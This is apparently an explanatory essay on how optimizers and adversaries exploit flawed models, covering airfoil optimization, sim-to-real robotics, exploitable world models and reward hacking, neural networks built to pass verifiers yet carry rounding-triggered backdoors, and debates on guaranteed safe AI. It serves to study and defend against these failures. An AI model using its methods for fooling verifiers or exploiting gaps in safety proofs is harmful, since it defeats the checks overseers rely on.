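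At first the optimizer made the wing too thin to build, so Drela added constraints on its thickness, edge angles and tendency to pitch. The optimizer then cut drag at the chosen condition by more than a tenth. But as the number of adjustable parameters grew, the range of conditions in which the new wing was better shrank almost to nothing.

Air flowing over such a wing separates from the surface and then reattaches, leaving a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble, which adds drag. The optimizer had put a small bump on the wing that filled this bubble. The bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes, so the fixed bump no longer lines up with it. At lower lift, the bump itself made the air separate and form an even larger bubble. At higher lift, it made the wing stall sooner.

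Scoring the wing at two lift coefficients produced two bumps, and the wing was still worse in practice than the original. Scoring it at six produced six bumps, with smaller penalties between those lift coefficients. Drela thought that with more test conditions the bumps would blend into a smooth surface, which would be slightly better than the original over part of the range. He wrote that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen the six-bump design.

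He concluded that the number of test conditions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because each added parameter lets the optimizer adjust finer details. Testing that many conditions takes a lot of computation, since each one requires its own flow calculation. The alternative is to allow fewer parameters or require a smooth surface, but that may rule out the best design.

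The constraints can also be incomplete. In a second example, Drela optimized a wing section for a jet at Mach 0.74 and fixed its thickness at one point. The program kept the thickness there but thinned the wing elsewhere, leaving too little room for the structure inside. With a better constraint, drag fell by 37% at Mach 0.74 but rose considerably at lower speeds. Drela then scored the design at four speeds instead of one and considered the result an attractive improvement on the original, although four slight bumps remained.

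He thought the optimizer had worked correctly each time and that he had posed the problem wrongly. But he found that nobody could know the right constraints in advance without long experience of similar designs.

### Robots that learn in simulation

Researchers who trained simulated creatures and robots ran into the same problem early. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual creatures that swam and walked, warned in 1994 that evolution would find any error in the simulated physics that gave a creature free energy. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey found that controllers evolved in simulation worked best on a real robot if the simulated noise was about as large as the real noise.

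Contact between objects is especially hard to simulate. Many simulators calculate contact force from how far two bodies overlap, as if a spring were pushing them apart. *Contact-UAN* (2026) notes that if a simulated humanoid robot starts with its feet exactly at floor level, the floor may not push back as it would on a real robot. Small differences in how a foot meets the ground can change the motion of the whole body, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

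In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a 40 mm block into a 42 mm hole. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn more reward. With an ordinary simulator and a hand-designed reward, the real robot succeeded in only 6 of 20 attempts.

They then made two changes based on one demonstration with the real robot. First, they adjusted the shapes of the simulated contact surfaces until replaying the robot's actions moved the simulated block more like the real one. Second, they rewarded the robot for making the same sequence of contacts as in the demonstration. In all four versions below, the robot picked up and aligned the block in the same way.

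| Contact surfaces | Reward | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Hand-designed | 6 of 20 |
| Original | Demonstrated contacts | 4 of 20 |
| Adjusted | Hand-designed | 10 of 20 |
| Adjusted | Demonstrated contacts | 16 of 20 |

The difference between 6 and 16 successes is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could easily be. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to reinforcement learning exploiting contacts that are impossible in reality. The success rates are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because a robot trained in an inaccurate simulator can fail even when the simulator's errors bring no extra reward.

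When the researchers replayed the recorded actions in the adjusted simulator, the simulated block was still 9.1 mm from the real one's position on average, compared with 13.1 mm before the adjustment. That error is much larger than the 2 mm of slack in the hole. The trained robot probably succeeded because it could correct its movements as it went and because the reward kept it close to contacts known to occur in reality.

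A more common fix is domain randomization, which trains the robot in many randomly altered versions of the simulator. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) varied the friction, the masses of a humanoid robot's parts and the strength of its motors. A behaviour that relies on one exact value of friction then earns little reward on average. Thompson's plan to use ten chips and Drela's use of several lift coefficients follow the same principle.

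The method makes the robot's behaviour passively robust over the chosen distribution of simulators. It may still fail on the real robot if all those simulators share the same mistake. For example, no friction value corrects a contact surface with the wrong shape. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) therefore disturbs the simulated joint torques during training, to represent physics that the usual parameters can't reproduce. *Contact-UAN* instead learns the difference between the simulated and real joint motors from data and adds it to the simulator as a correction.

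### Reversed rankings

These repairs raise the question of how good a model must be before an optimizer can use it safely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a partial answer for systems with a finite number of states. At each step, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. A transition model T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value J_T(π) is the average total reward it earns under T, with later rewards reduced by a factor γ for each step of delay.

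Let T be the real system and T′ the model. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is better in reality, but π′ is better in the model. The definition adapts Joar Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition of reward hacking, where the optimizer works with the wrong reward instead of the wrong model.

The main theorem applies to sets of policies that allow small adjustments to every action probability in any direction. On such a set, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

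For example, suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, a and b. In reality, raising either one increases the policy's value by 1.00 per unit. In the model, the increase is 1.00 per unit for a and 1.01 for b. An engineer can raise either a by 0.1 or b by 0.0995. Raising a is better in reality, because it adds 0.1 instead of 0.0995, but raising b is better in the model, where it adds about 0.1005 instead of 0.1.

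This works whenever some small change in policy increases the value in reality and decreases it in the model, or the reverse. Such a change exists unless the direction of steepest improvement is always the same in both. The hardest part of the proof shows that if the directions match throughout even a small region of policies, the ranking of all policies must be the same in reality and in the model.

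Restricting the search to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. Choosing from a short list of fixed plans may avoid it, since two different models can rank a few plans in the same order. But nobody knows a general condition that guarantees this.

The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that an optimizer will find one or that the loss would matter. In the example above, the loss from choosing the wrong change is 0.0005. The theorem would also apply to a model whose probabilities were wrong only in the twelfth decimal place, an error no engineer would worry about. It does not cover systems with continuous states, such as robot arms and wings, although optimizers have exploited models of those too.

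### The safe horizon

To separate large reversals from negligible ones, the paper calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each. It then derives how far ahead an agent can plan before this becomes possible. The planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The model error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of next states. No such disagreement is possible if the horizon is at most

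H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Reducing the error a hundredfold therefore lengthens the horizon only about ninefold. Many robot controllers choose an action 50 times a second, and at that rate 11 steps take 0.22 seconds. This comparison is rough because a real robot's states are continuous.

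The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions, as a simple machine demonstrates. It earns 1 per step while it runs, and it has two buttons, one of which the agent must press at each step. In reality, button A is safe and button B has a 1% chance of stopping the machine for good. In the model, the buttons are swapped. With a horizon of 11 steps, always pressing the safe button earns 11, while always pressing the risky one earns

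11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10.

A is therefore exactly 1 better than B in reality and exactly 1 worse in the model. Both differences exceed 1 at any longer horizon. Other pairs of models with the same error may disagree much less, so planning beyond the safe horizon is not always harmful.

The proof also shows that, within the safe horizon, each policy's value in the model is within ε of its real value. The policy that scores best in the model is therefore at most 2ε worse in reality than the best real policy, since the model's estimate may be up to ε too high for the first and up to ε too low for the second.

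### Average and worst-case error

The formula requires δ, which is hard to measure. If a single event has a probability near one half, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 trials. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 25 million. The ninefold gain in horizon therefore requires about ten thousand times as much data for every action in every state.

Developers usually report a model's average prediction error instead, which can be far smaller than δ. Suppose a model is exact for all but one in 10,000 combinations of state and action, and completely wrong for that one. Using its average error of 0.0001 in place of δ would give a safe horizon of 101 steps, but δ is 1, so the safe horizon is 2 steps. An agent acting at random would seldom reach the faulty combination, but an optimizer will steer towards it if the model predicts a high reward there.

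Some planning methods account for model error. MOReL, introduced in 2020, learns a model from recorded data and treats any action whose outcome is too uncertain as leading to a state from which the agent cannot escape, so policies that rely on such actions score badly. This helps where the method detects that the model is unreliable, but not where the model is wrong and appears certain. Robust planning instead chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over a set of possible models, and its guarantee holds if the real system is in that set.

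## Neural networks that pass verification and misbehave when run

An optimizer usually exploits errors in a model by accident, but someone who submits a neural network for a safety check can deliberately design it to behave well in the checking program's mathematical model and badly on a real computer.

### What a verifier proves

A neural network that classifies images passes the pixel values through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and usually replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer gives each class a score, and the network picks the class with the highest score.

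Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such change exists near a given image x. For a chosen distance ε, it tries to prove that

class(x′) = class(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

This is adversarial robustness, where A is the set of all images within ε of x.

Complete verifiers always reach an answer if they have enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes fail to prove a true statement. One incomplete method calculates a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly the gap between the highest score and any other can change as the image changes. If the gap at x exceeds Lε, it stays positive everywhere within ε of x. With L = 5 and ε = 0.3, a gap above 1.5 is large enough.

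Most verifiers of both kinds treat the network's weights and sums as real numbers with unlimited precision.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds every result. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 1, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, but near 100 million they are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Let a = 1, b = 10⁸ and c = −10⁸. Then

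(a + b) + c = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

a + (b + c) = 1 + 0 = 1.

Later layers can amplify such a difference enough to change the network's classification. If the next layer multiplies this result by 1,000 and adds it to the score of one class, that class gains either nothing or 1,000 points. Even an error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ grows to 0.6 after seven layers that each multiply it by ten.

The order of addition varies between chips and between programs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, does not specify this order.

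### Attacking a network and designing one

Jia and Rinard (2020) tried two kinds of attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. In one, the adversary can choose only the input and has to find a weakness in a network that somebody else trained. In the other, the adversary supplies the network and can build the weakness in.

For the first attack, they trained two image classifiers and dimmed each test image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just verify that the classifier was robust on it. They then took the nearby image closest to being misclassified and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed its predicted class. They tried this on 64 images with five ways of computing the network, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those successes.

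This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier, because its looser bounds kept it from certifying any of the borderline digit images the researchers tried. They therefore designed a network that CROWN would wrongly certify. In exact arithmetic, one neuron's value never rises above zero, but its bias brings it as close to zero as possible. The network chooses a class by comparing that neuron's output with a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding errors could lift the neuron's output above the constant and change the class. Extra layers could then multiply the scores by 10 million to make them look normal.

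In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a switch that rounding could turn fully on or off. Its central neuron calculates ω − ω + 1, where ω is a number such as 10¹⁷, so large that adding 1 to it leaves it unchanged even in 64-bit arithmetic. The deployed network subtracts ω from itself before adding 1, so it gets 1. The verifier, MIPVerify, relies on general-purpose optimization software, which evidently lost the 1 and treated the neuron's output as always zero. The switch fooled MIPVerify with all three optimization programs the team tried, at every setting.

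The team used the switch to give a classifier of handwritten digits a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input activates. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every image of the data set, so ordinary tests never reveal the backdoor. MIPVerify reported that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors in 4.38% of test images, the same as for the original network, but such changes could actually cause errors in 100% of them.

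A weight of 10¹⁷ would look suspicious, but the designer can spread a large factor over many layers. With 20 layers, a factor of 2⁵⁴ needs weights of only about 6.5. At least 92% of the networks disguised this way still fooled MIPVerify with all three optimization programs.

Zombori and colleagues also found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion is a simple defence against this design. The two copies of ω then differ by up to about 10⁸, which is far larger than the 1. Half the time this disables the switch permanently. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can detect it. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same. The team expected other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

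### Networks that respond to the computer they run on

In the attack on MIPVerify, the deployed network computed the right value and the verifier's software made the rounding error. A verifier with exact arithmetic would have found the backdoor, but exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help if the deployed network makes the rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that respond to the execution environment, such as the order of addition or the precision, instead of to an input.

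A verifier that correctly uses real-number arithmetic calculates the sum of a, b and c as 1. Rigorous interval bounds may give the same result, because they only have to enclose the exact value. Suppose the designer makes the network safe when the sum is 1 and harmful when it is 0. The verifier certifies the network, which then misbehaves on any computer that adds a and b first in float32. A change in precision can also trigger the misbehavior. 64-bit arithmetic represents 100,000,001 exactly, so the sum is 1 in either order, and the network would pass a 64-bit test but could fail in 32-bit use. Even a carefully computed proof about the real-number network cannot rule out these failures.

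Differences between chips are enough to make a network behave differently. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered three standard image classifiers so that two NVIDIA graphics cards gave different answers for the same chosen image:

1. They adjusted the weights until the image's two highest scores were almost tied.
2. They made 256 variants of the network. Half had their weights rearranged in a way that changes only the order of addition, and half had five bits flipped in their weights.
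3. They ran the variants on both cards and stopped if one gave different answers. Otherwise they repeated the process, up to six times.

The attack worked more than 94% of the time for most pairs of cards, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. It failed for one classifier on a pair of cards that produced identical bits. It became ineffective when the team tried to plant more than four images in one network.

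These networks would pass a test on the wrong card, but probably not robustness verification. An image whose two highest scores are almost tied is not robust, so a verifier should not certify it.

### Why ordinary networks rarely show the problem

Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny compared with most gaps between scores. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and rounding changes them by up to 10⁻⁵, only about one image in a million is close enough to a tie for rounding to matter. Training also tends to produce networks that tolerate small numerical changes. When Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of their digit classifier by up to 0.1%, its accuracy fell only from 98.11% to 98.10%.

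Murray used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues to compare ordinary networks with designed ones. The certifier applies the Lipschitz method in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

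Murray then added one million to the output of every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and changed the biases in the output layer to cancel it. In real arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But float32 numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, and the rounding errors remain after the million has cancelled. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray showed that 24 of those certificates were false by finding another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370, or 7.9% of those issued, for a classifier of small photographs. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss cases.

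Benchmarks built from ordinary networks would not reveal this weakness. Manino and colleagues translated networks from an annual verification competition into C code, which fixes the order of operations. Of 208 properties that verifiers had shown to be false, 206 were also false for the C version. The real-number model was therefore nearly always adequate for these networks, but nobody had designed them to exploit rounding.

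The competition's scoring could also hide such errors. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but that the organizers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organizers check that input with a single program. A violation that occurs only on other hardware would fail this check. If every tool assumes real arithmetic, they may all give the same wrong answer without losing points.

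### Bounding the rounding error

Verifying each network for a slightly larger distance than necessary can reliably account for rounding error only if the extra distance depends on the network. Jia and Rinard reject a fixed allowance because a designer can amplify the rounding error beyond any such allowance.

Murray calculates one from a standard bound. If a neuron adds n products in float32, in any order, the rounding error is at most about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 500 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is at most 0.0003. For the three numbers a, b and c, the bound is about 36, so a verifier that uses it cannot assume that the answer is 1.

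Murray follows these errors through the layers and certifies an image only if

gap − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ bounds it at any point within ε of x. The check needs both because rounding may make the computed gap too large at x and too small at x′.

The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows the percentage of test cases it still certified for ordinary networks. The last column uses tighter bounds, which Murray obtained by also running each network in 64-bit arithmetic.

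| Data | Assuming real arithmetic | With rounding bounds | With tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| Particle collisions | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Small photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Photograph classifiers lose the most certificates because their inputs' pixel values are large compared with ε, which makes the rounding bound large compared with Lε. The 62-class character classifier has the same architecture but loses few, so network size is not the main reason. Each check takes about 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost far more of its certificates on most of these data sets, even when Murray undercounted ERAN's rounding errors.

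The method certifies nothing for the networks with the added million. This is safe, but the user does not learn whether a particular image is robust. The method also certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The photograph classifier adds 3,072 products in its first layer, and nu is 1.5 at 16-bit precision, so the error bound is larger than the numbers being added. This is a serious limitation because many AI chips are optimised for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the Python program that applies it, and leaves specialised hardware to future work.

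Verifying the network's actual code would avoid the need for a separate rounding bound. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, including whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no usable answer for the rest.

### Fixing the order of addition

A fixed order of addition would give the verifier one calculation to model. This is achievable on identical hardware, because software choices and the input's shape mostly determine the order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found only one source of true randomness, in a few routines where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

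Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of addition for each request. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a fixed order prevents this but can require extra work, such as splitting a sum into parts when the processor is already busy. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), one set of fixed-order routines reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Detent* (2026), however, reports nearly normal speed with a system that keeps the batch from affecting which routine the server uses.

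Another approach is to round only the final sum. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that this gives the same result regardless of the order in which the numbers are added. For a, b and c, the answer is always 1. This approach requires a very wide register (2,098 bits for sums of 64-bit numbers).

Neither repair makes the real-number model correct. A designer can put the additions in separate layers, so that one neuron calculates 1 + 10⁸ and rounds it to 10⁸, and the next subtracts 10⁸ and gets 0. Every computer then outputs 0, so a test would show the output users will get, but a verifier that assumes real arithmetic still calculates 1. The verifier has to model the rounding, and its proof then covers only computers that round the same way.

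Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network's values to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error, so the verifier and the deployed network agree exactly. The designer then has no rounding error to exploit, but people have to train and verify networks in this restricted form, which researchers had studied much less at the time.

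## Verifying physical systems against a capable AI

A proof that accounts for every rounding error in a neural network still covers only the network's calculations. Some researchers want to prove that an AI's actions in the physical world are safe. Such a proof needs a model of that world, and a capable AI may find where the model is wrong.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more intelligent than people, because even such an AI cannot do something provably impossible. They proposed hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a proof that it meets stated requirements. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof.

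Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches, which share three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

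Nobody has to understand how the AI works as long as the verifier can check the AI's plans. The specification also sets a standard to meet rather than a score to maximise, so the AI gains nothing by optimising a plan further once it passes. The AI may still search the passing plans for the one that best serves some other goal.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such a proof. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. Test results also hold only while conditions stay the same. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only until other drivers start to treat such cars differently. Even this conclusion is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the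 test. Being 95% confident that the rate is lower takes about three million miles without a failure.

The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should err on the side of including too much. The paper ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
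| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people can compare with their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels. A robot might have a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For people, the paper suggests using a model that allows a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and having the verifier check the specification against each of them.

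Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that such proofs "will not be guarantees about the world itself". His example was the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its onboard software, but nobody had proved that the lander would touch down safely or that no transistor in its computer would fail. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, grants that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model must be sound, not exact, to support one.

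### Sound models and accurate models

Leaving out probabilities, which the full definition includes, a sound abstraction works as follows. Each state x of the real system corresponds to one or more states s of the model. Write x → x′ if the real system can move from x to x′, and s → s′ for a step in the model. The model is sound if

whenever x → x′ and s represents x, there is a step s → s′ such that s′ represents x′.

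By induction, every possible history of the real system has a matching history in the model. Suppose every model state that represents a dangerous situation is labeled "unsafe". If no history in the model reaches an unsafe state, the real system cannot reach a dangerous situation. The model may also contain histories that could never happen in the real system. These can make the verifier reject a safe system, but not approve a dangerous one.

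Engineers usually want a model to predict well in ordinary use. Suppose a computer chip has to stay below 50 °C even if its cooling fails. Warming the chip by 1 °C takes 50 joules, and it draws about 50 watts when running ordinary programs, so without cooling it warms by about 1 °C a second. A model fitted to ordinary programs might predict a rise of at most 1.1 °C a second and almost never be wrong. But if the power supply can deliver 200 watts, conservation of energy allows a rise of up to 4 °C a second.

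A controller reads the chip's temperature once a second, with an error of up to 1 °C, and cuts the power if the reading reaches a set limit. According to the fitted model, a limit of 47.9 °C is safe because the true temperature is at most 48.9 °C when the reading is just under the limit, and at most 50 °C one second later. But an attacker who writes a program that draws the full 200 watts can drive the chip to 52.9 °C.

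The sound model requires a limit of 45 °C, since 45 + 1 + 4 = 50. It predicts ordinary behaviour badly because it allows any rise from 0 to 4 °C, although the actual rise is nearly always about 1 °C. Its guarantee holds for every program, but the lower limit reduces the operating range by 2.9 °C.

The reply to critics describes a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers represented the rubber with three extra springs. This model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but it has no certified limit on its error, so it offers no protection against an opponent who looks for strokes that the springs represent badly.

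### What interval bounds cost

A sound model often tracks a range for each quantity instead of a single value. Interval arithmetic calculates with these ranges by taking the worst case at every operation. Omohundro, commenting on Dickson's essay in August 2024, illustrated a drawback with the expression x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The method takes 0 − 1 as the smallest result and 1 − 0 as the largest, so it returns [−1, 1]. The true result is always 0, but the method doesn't account for both terms being the same number.

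Dividing the range into pieces reduces the error. With n equal pieces, each piece gives [−1/n, 1/n], so a result accurate to 0.001 takes a thousand pieces. This quickly becomes impractical with several variables, since dividing the ranges of ten variables this way produces 10³⁰ combinations. The alternative is to track how the quantities depend on one another, which gives exactly 0 for x − x without dividing the range but takes more bookkeeping in a long calculation.

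Errors of this kind can also grow with time. Suppose an object is up to 1 °C warmer than the room and loses half of the difference every minute. If a verifier computes the new difference as x − 0.5x, with x in [0, 1], it gets [−0.5, 1] after the first step. Every further step makes the range 1.5 times as wide, so after ten minutes it spans about 58 °C, although the real difference is below 0.001 °C. Writing 0.5x instead fixes the problem here, but the equations of a real controller rarely simplify so easily. A verifier with loose bounds may be unable to approve a safe system for more than a few steps.

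A proof does not always have to follow a system step by step. Omohundro's example was a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, without friction. Its total energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never changes, so its displacement x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long it swings. This bound holds only if nobody pushes the mass. If an adversary can apply a force of up to F, always in the direction of motion, each half cycle adds 2F/k to the swing, and n cycles add 4nF/k. With a force that would hold the mass steadily one micrometre from its resting place, a thousand cycles add 4 mm. Friction eventually limits the growth, but a proof that ignores the adversary's force gives a bound that the adversary can exceed.

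### Chance that an adversary can influence

Omohundro separated two kinds of uncertainty. Ordinary probability is adequate for events that an adversary cannot affect, but it can fail for quantities that look random and that the adversary can influence. For example, mechanical engineers have reliable models of how steel beams bend, but someone who tampers with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. A designer can sometimes put a quantity beyond the adversary's influence, as secret randomization does for errors on a communication channel.

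This distinction affects two calculations in the position paper. One bounds the probability that two redundant components both fail at 1/n², if each fails with probability at most 1/n. Like von Neumann's majority vote, this bound depends on the failures being independent, and an attacker may be able to make the components fail together.

The other calculation allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan the verifier has proved safe for n steps remains safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 90%. But ε must hold for the steps the AI actually chooses. An error rate measured in ordinary operation can't be used for ε, for the same reason that a model's average error can't be used to set a safe planning horizon.

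Omohundro proposes modeling each layer of engineering in terms of the layer beneath it. Digital logic depends on a chip's physical layout, which depends on electrodynamics and the physics of materials. For Rowhammer, his example of an attack on a lower layer, he wanted a formal electrodynamic model, a provable description of every harmful access pattern, and AI tools that would rewrite programs so that they never produce those patterns. The plan requires a more complete model of memory chips than designers have had, since existing models have disagreed with measurements.

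At the bottom of the stack, Omohundro relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics fully accounts for everyday phenomena. By this account, the theory is reliable for energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. To leave this regime deliberately, an adversary would need something like the Large Hadron Collider, whose 27 km ring produces collisions of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts. Omohundro proposed calculating how much time and energy an AI would need to leave the regime, and designing infrastructure to detect the attempt. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification forbid the AI from taking the system into conditions where the physics is uncertain.

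Other participants doubted that this helps. Nobody can use quantum field theory to work out how water freezes under pressure without experimental data. Engineers connect one layer to the next with approximations that suit the problem, fill the gaps with measurements, and overbuild to suppress effects they cannot calculate. A defender of Omohundro's position answered that each approximation has known limits, and that an engineer in doubt can do a more accurate calculation.

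Past attacks support the doubters' view of the middle layers. Rowhammer, Spectre and the acoustic attacks on gyroscopes all used effects that established physics allows but the simplified model left out. A complete theory of the underlying physics therefore gives no protection until someone soundly derives the engineering model from it.

### Bridge rules and hostile designers

Omohundro thought engineering rules were already formal enough to build on. In the discussion he pointed to bridges, which engineers design with equations, tables of material properties and known limits for both. An AI could write these rules in Lean, design a bridge, and supply a proof that the bridge follows them. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the AI or an expert who might be incompetent or corrupt.

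The rules work well in ordinary use. Dalrymple and colleagues cite estimates that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Another commenter replied that this success depends on designers who want their bridges to stand. Somebody who wanted a bridge to collapse could search for a design that follows every rule and still fails. Such a search might find a design prone to flutter, which destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. For example, a rule might require the deck to withstand three times the steady force of the strongest expected wind. A hostile designer could satisfy it and still choose a cross-section and stiffness that make the deck twist itself apart in a moderate wind. A correct Lean proof that the design obeys the rule would not rule out this collapse.

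Omohundro largely agreed. He claimed only that a formal version of current rules would be at least as good as today's practice, and better in that people could be sure the designer had followed it. He did not expect today's practice to withstand powerful adversaries, and wanted proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of them. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can write rules that would support such proofs. Engineers can add a rule for flutter because they now understand the effect. But a rule against every way a bridge could fail has to come from a sound model of bridges, which lessons from past collapses do not provide.

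The strength of a proof as evidence of safety also depends on who chose the design. A proof that a bridge follows the rules is good evidence that it is safe if the designer was honest, because honest designers rarely produce an unsafe design that follows the rules. The proof is much weaker evidence if the designer searched for such a design, as it is for neural networks built to fool a verifier.

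### How much detail is enough

In March 2024 a container ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, killing six people. Omohundro cited the accident as a failure that better design could have prevented. Another commenter asked how anyone could prove that a ship will not lose power. A model based on basic physics would be far too large to analyse. With a circuit diagram the proof is trivial, because the diagram assumes that power sources never fail. No level of detail in between is obviously right, and an attacker can choose a threat that depends on finer details than the designer's model includes.

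Omohundro answered that nobody can prevent every physical failure. Engineers can limit how often failures occur, how much harm they do, and how easily an adversary can trigger them. He asked why the ship had no anchor that dropped automatically and why no tugboats had accompanied it.

A safety proof could rely on the tugboats instead of a model of the generator. It would assume that the ship can lose power at any moment, for any reason. Suppose tugs can stop a ship of this size within 500 m at the harbour speed limit. If every ship must have tugs attached before it comes within 500 m of a bridge, the bridge is safe from ships that lose power. The proof then depends on the tugs, the speed limit and the 500 m stopping distance, all of which are easier to check than every possible cause of a blackout.

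A model is therefore detailed enough when it limits the effect of everything it leaves out, for every action the adversary can take. The chip's sound model does not meet this standard because it gives the whole chip one temperature, which is reasonable if programs spread their work evenly. An attacker might concentrate all 200 watts in a tenth of the chip. That part would warm by one degree for every 5 joules, so if the heat did not spread, it could rise by 40 °C between two readings. To keep the rise within 4 °C, the controller would need to read a sensor in every such region ten times a second.

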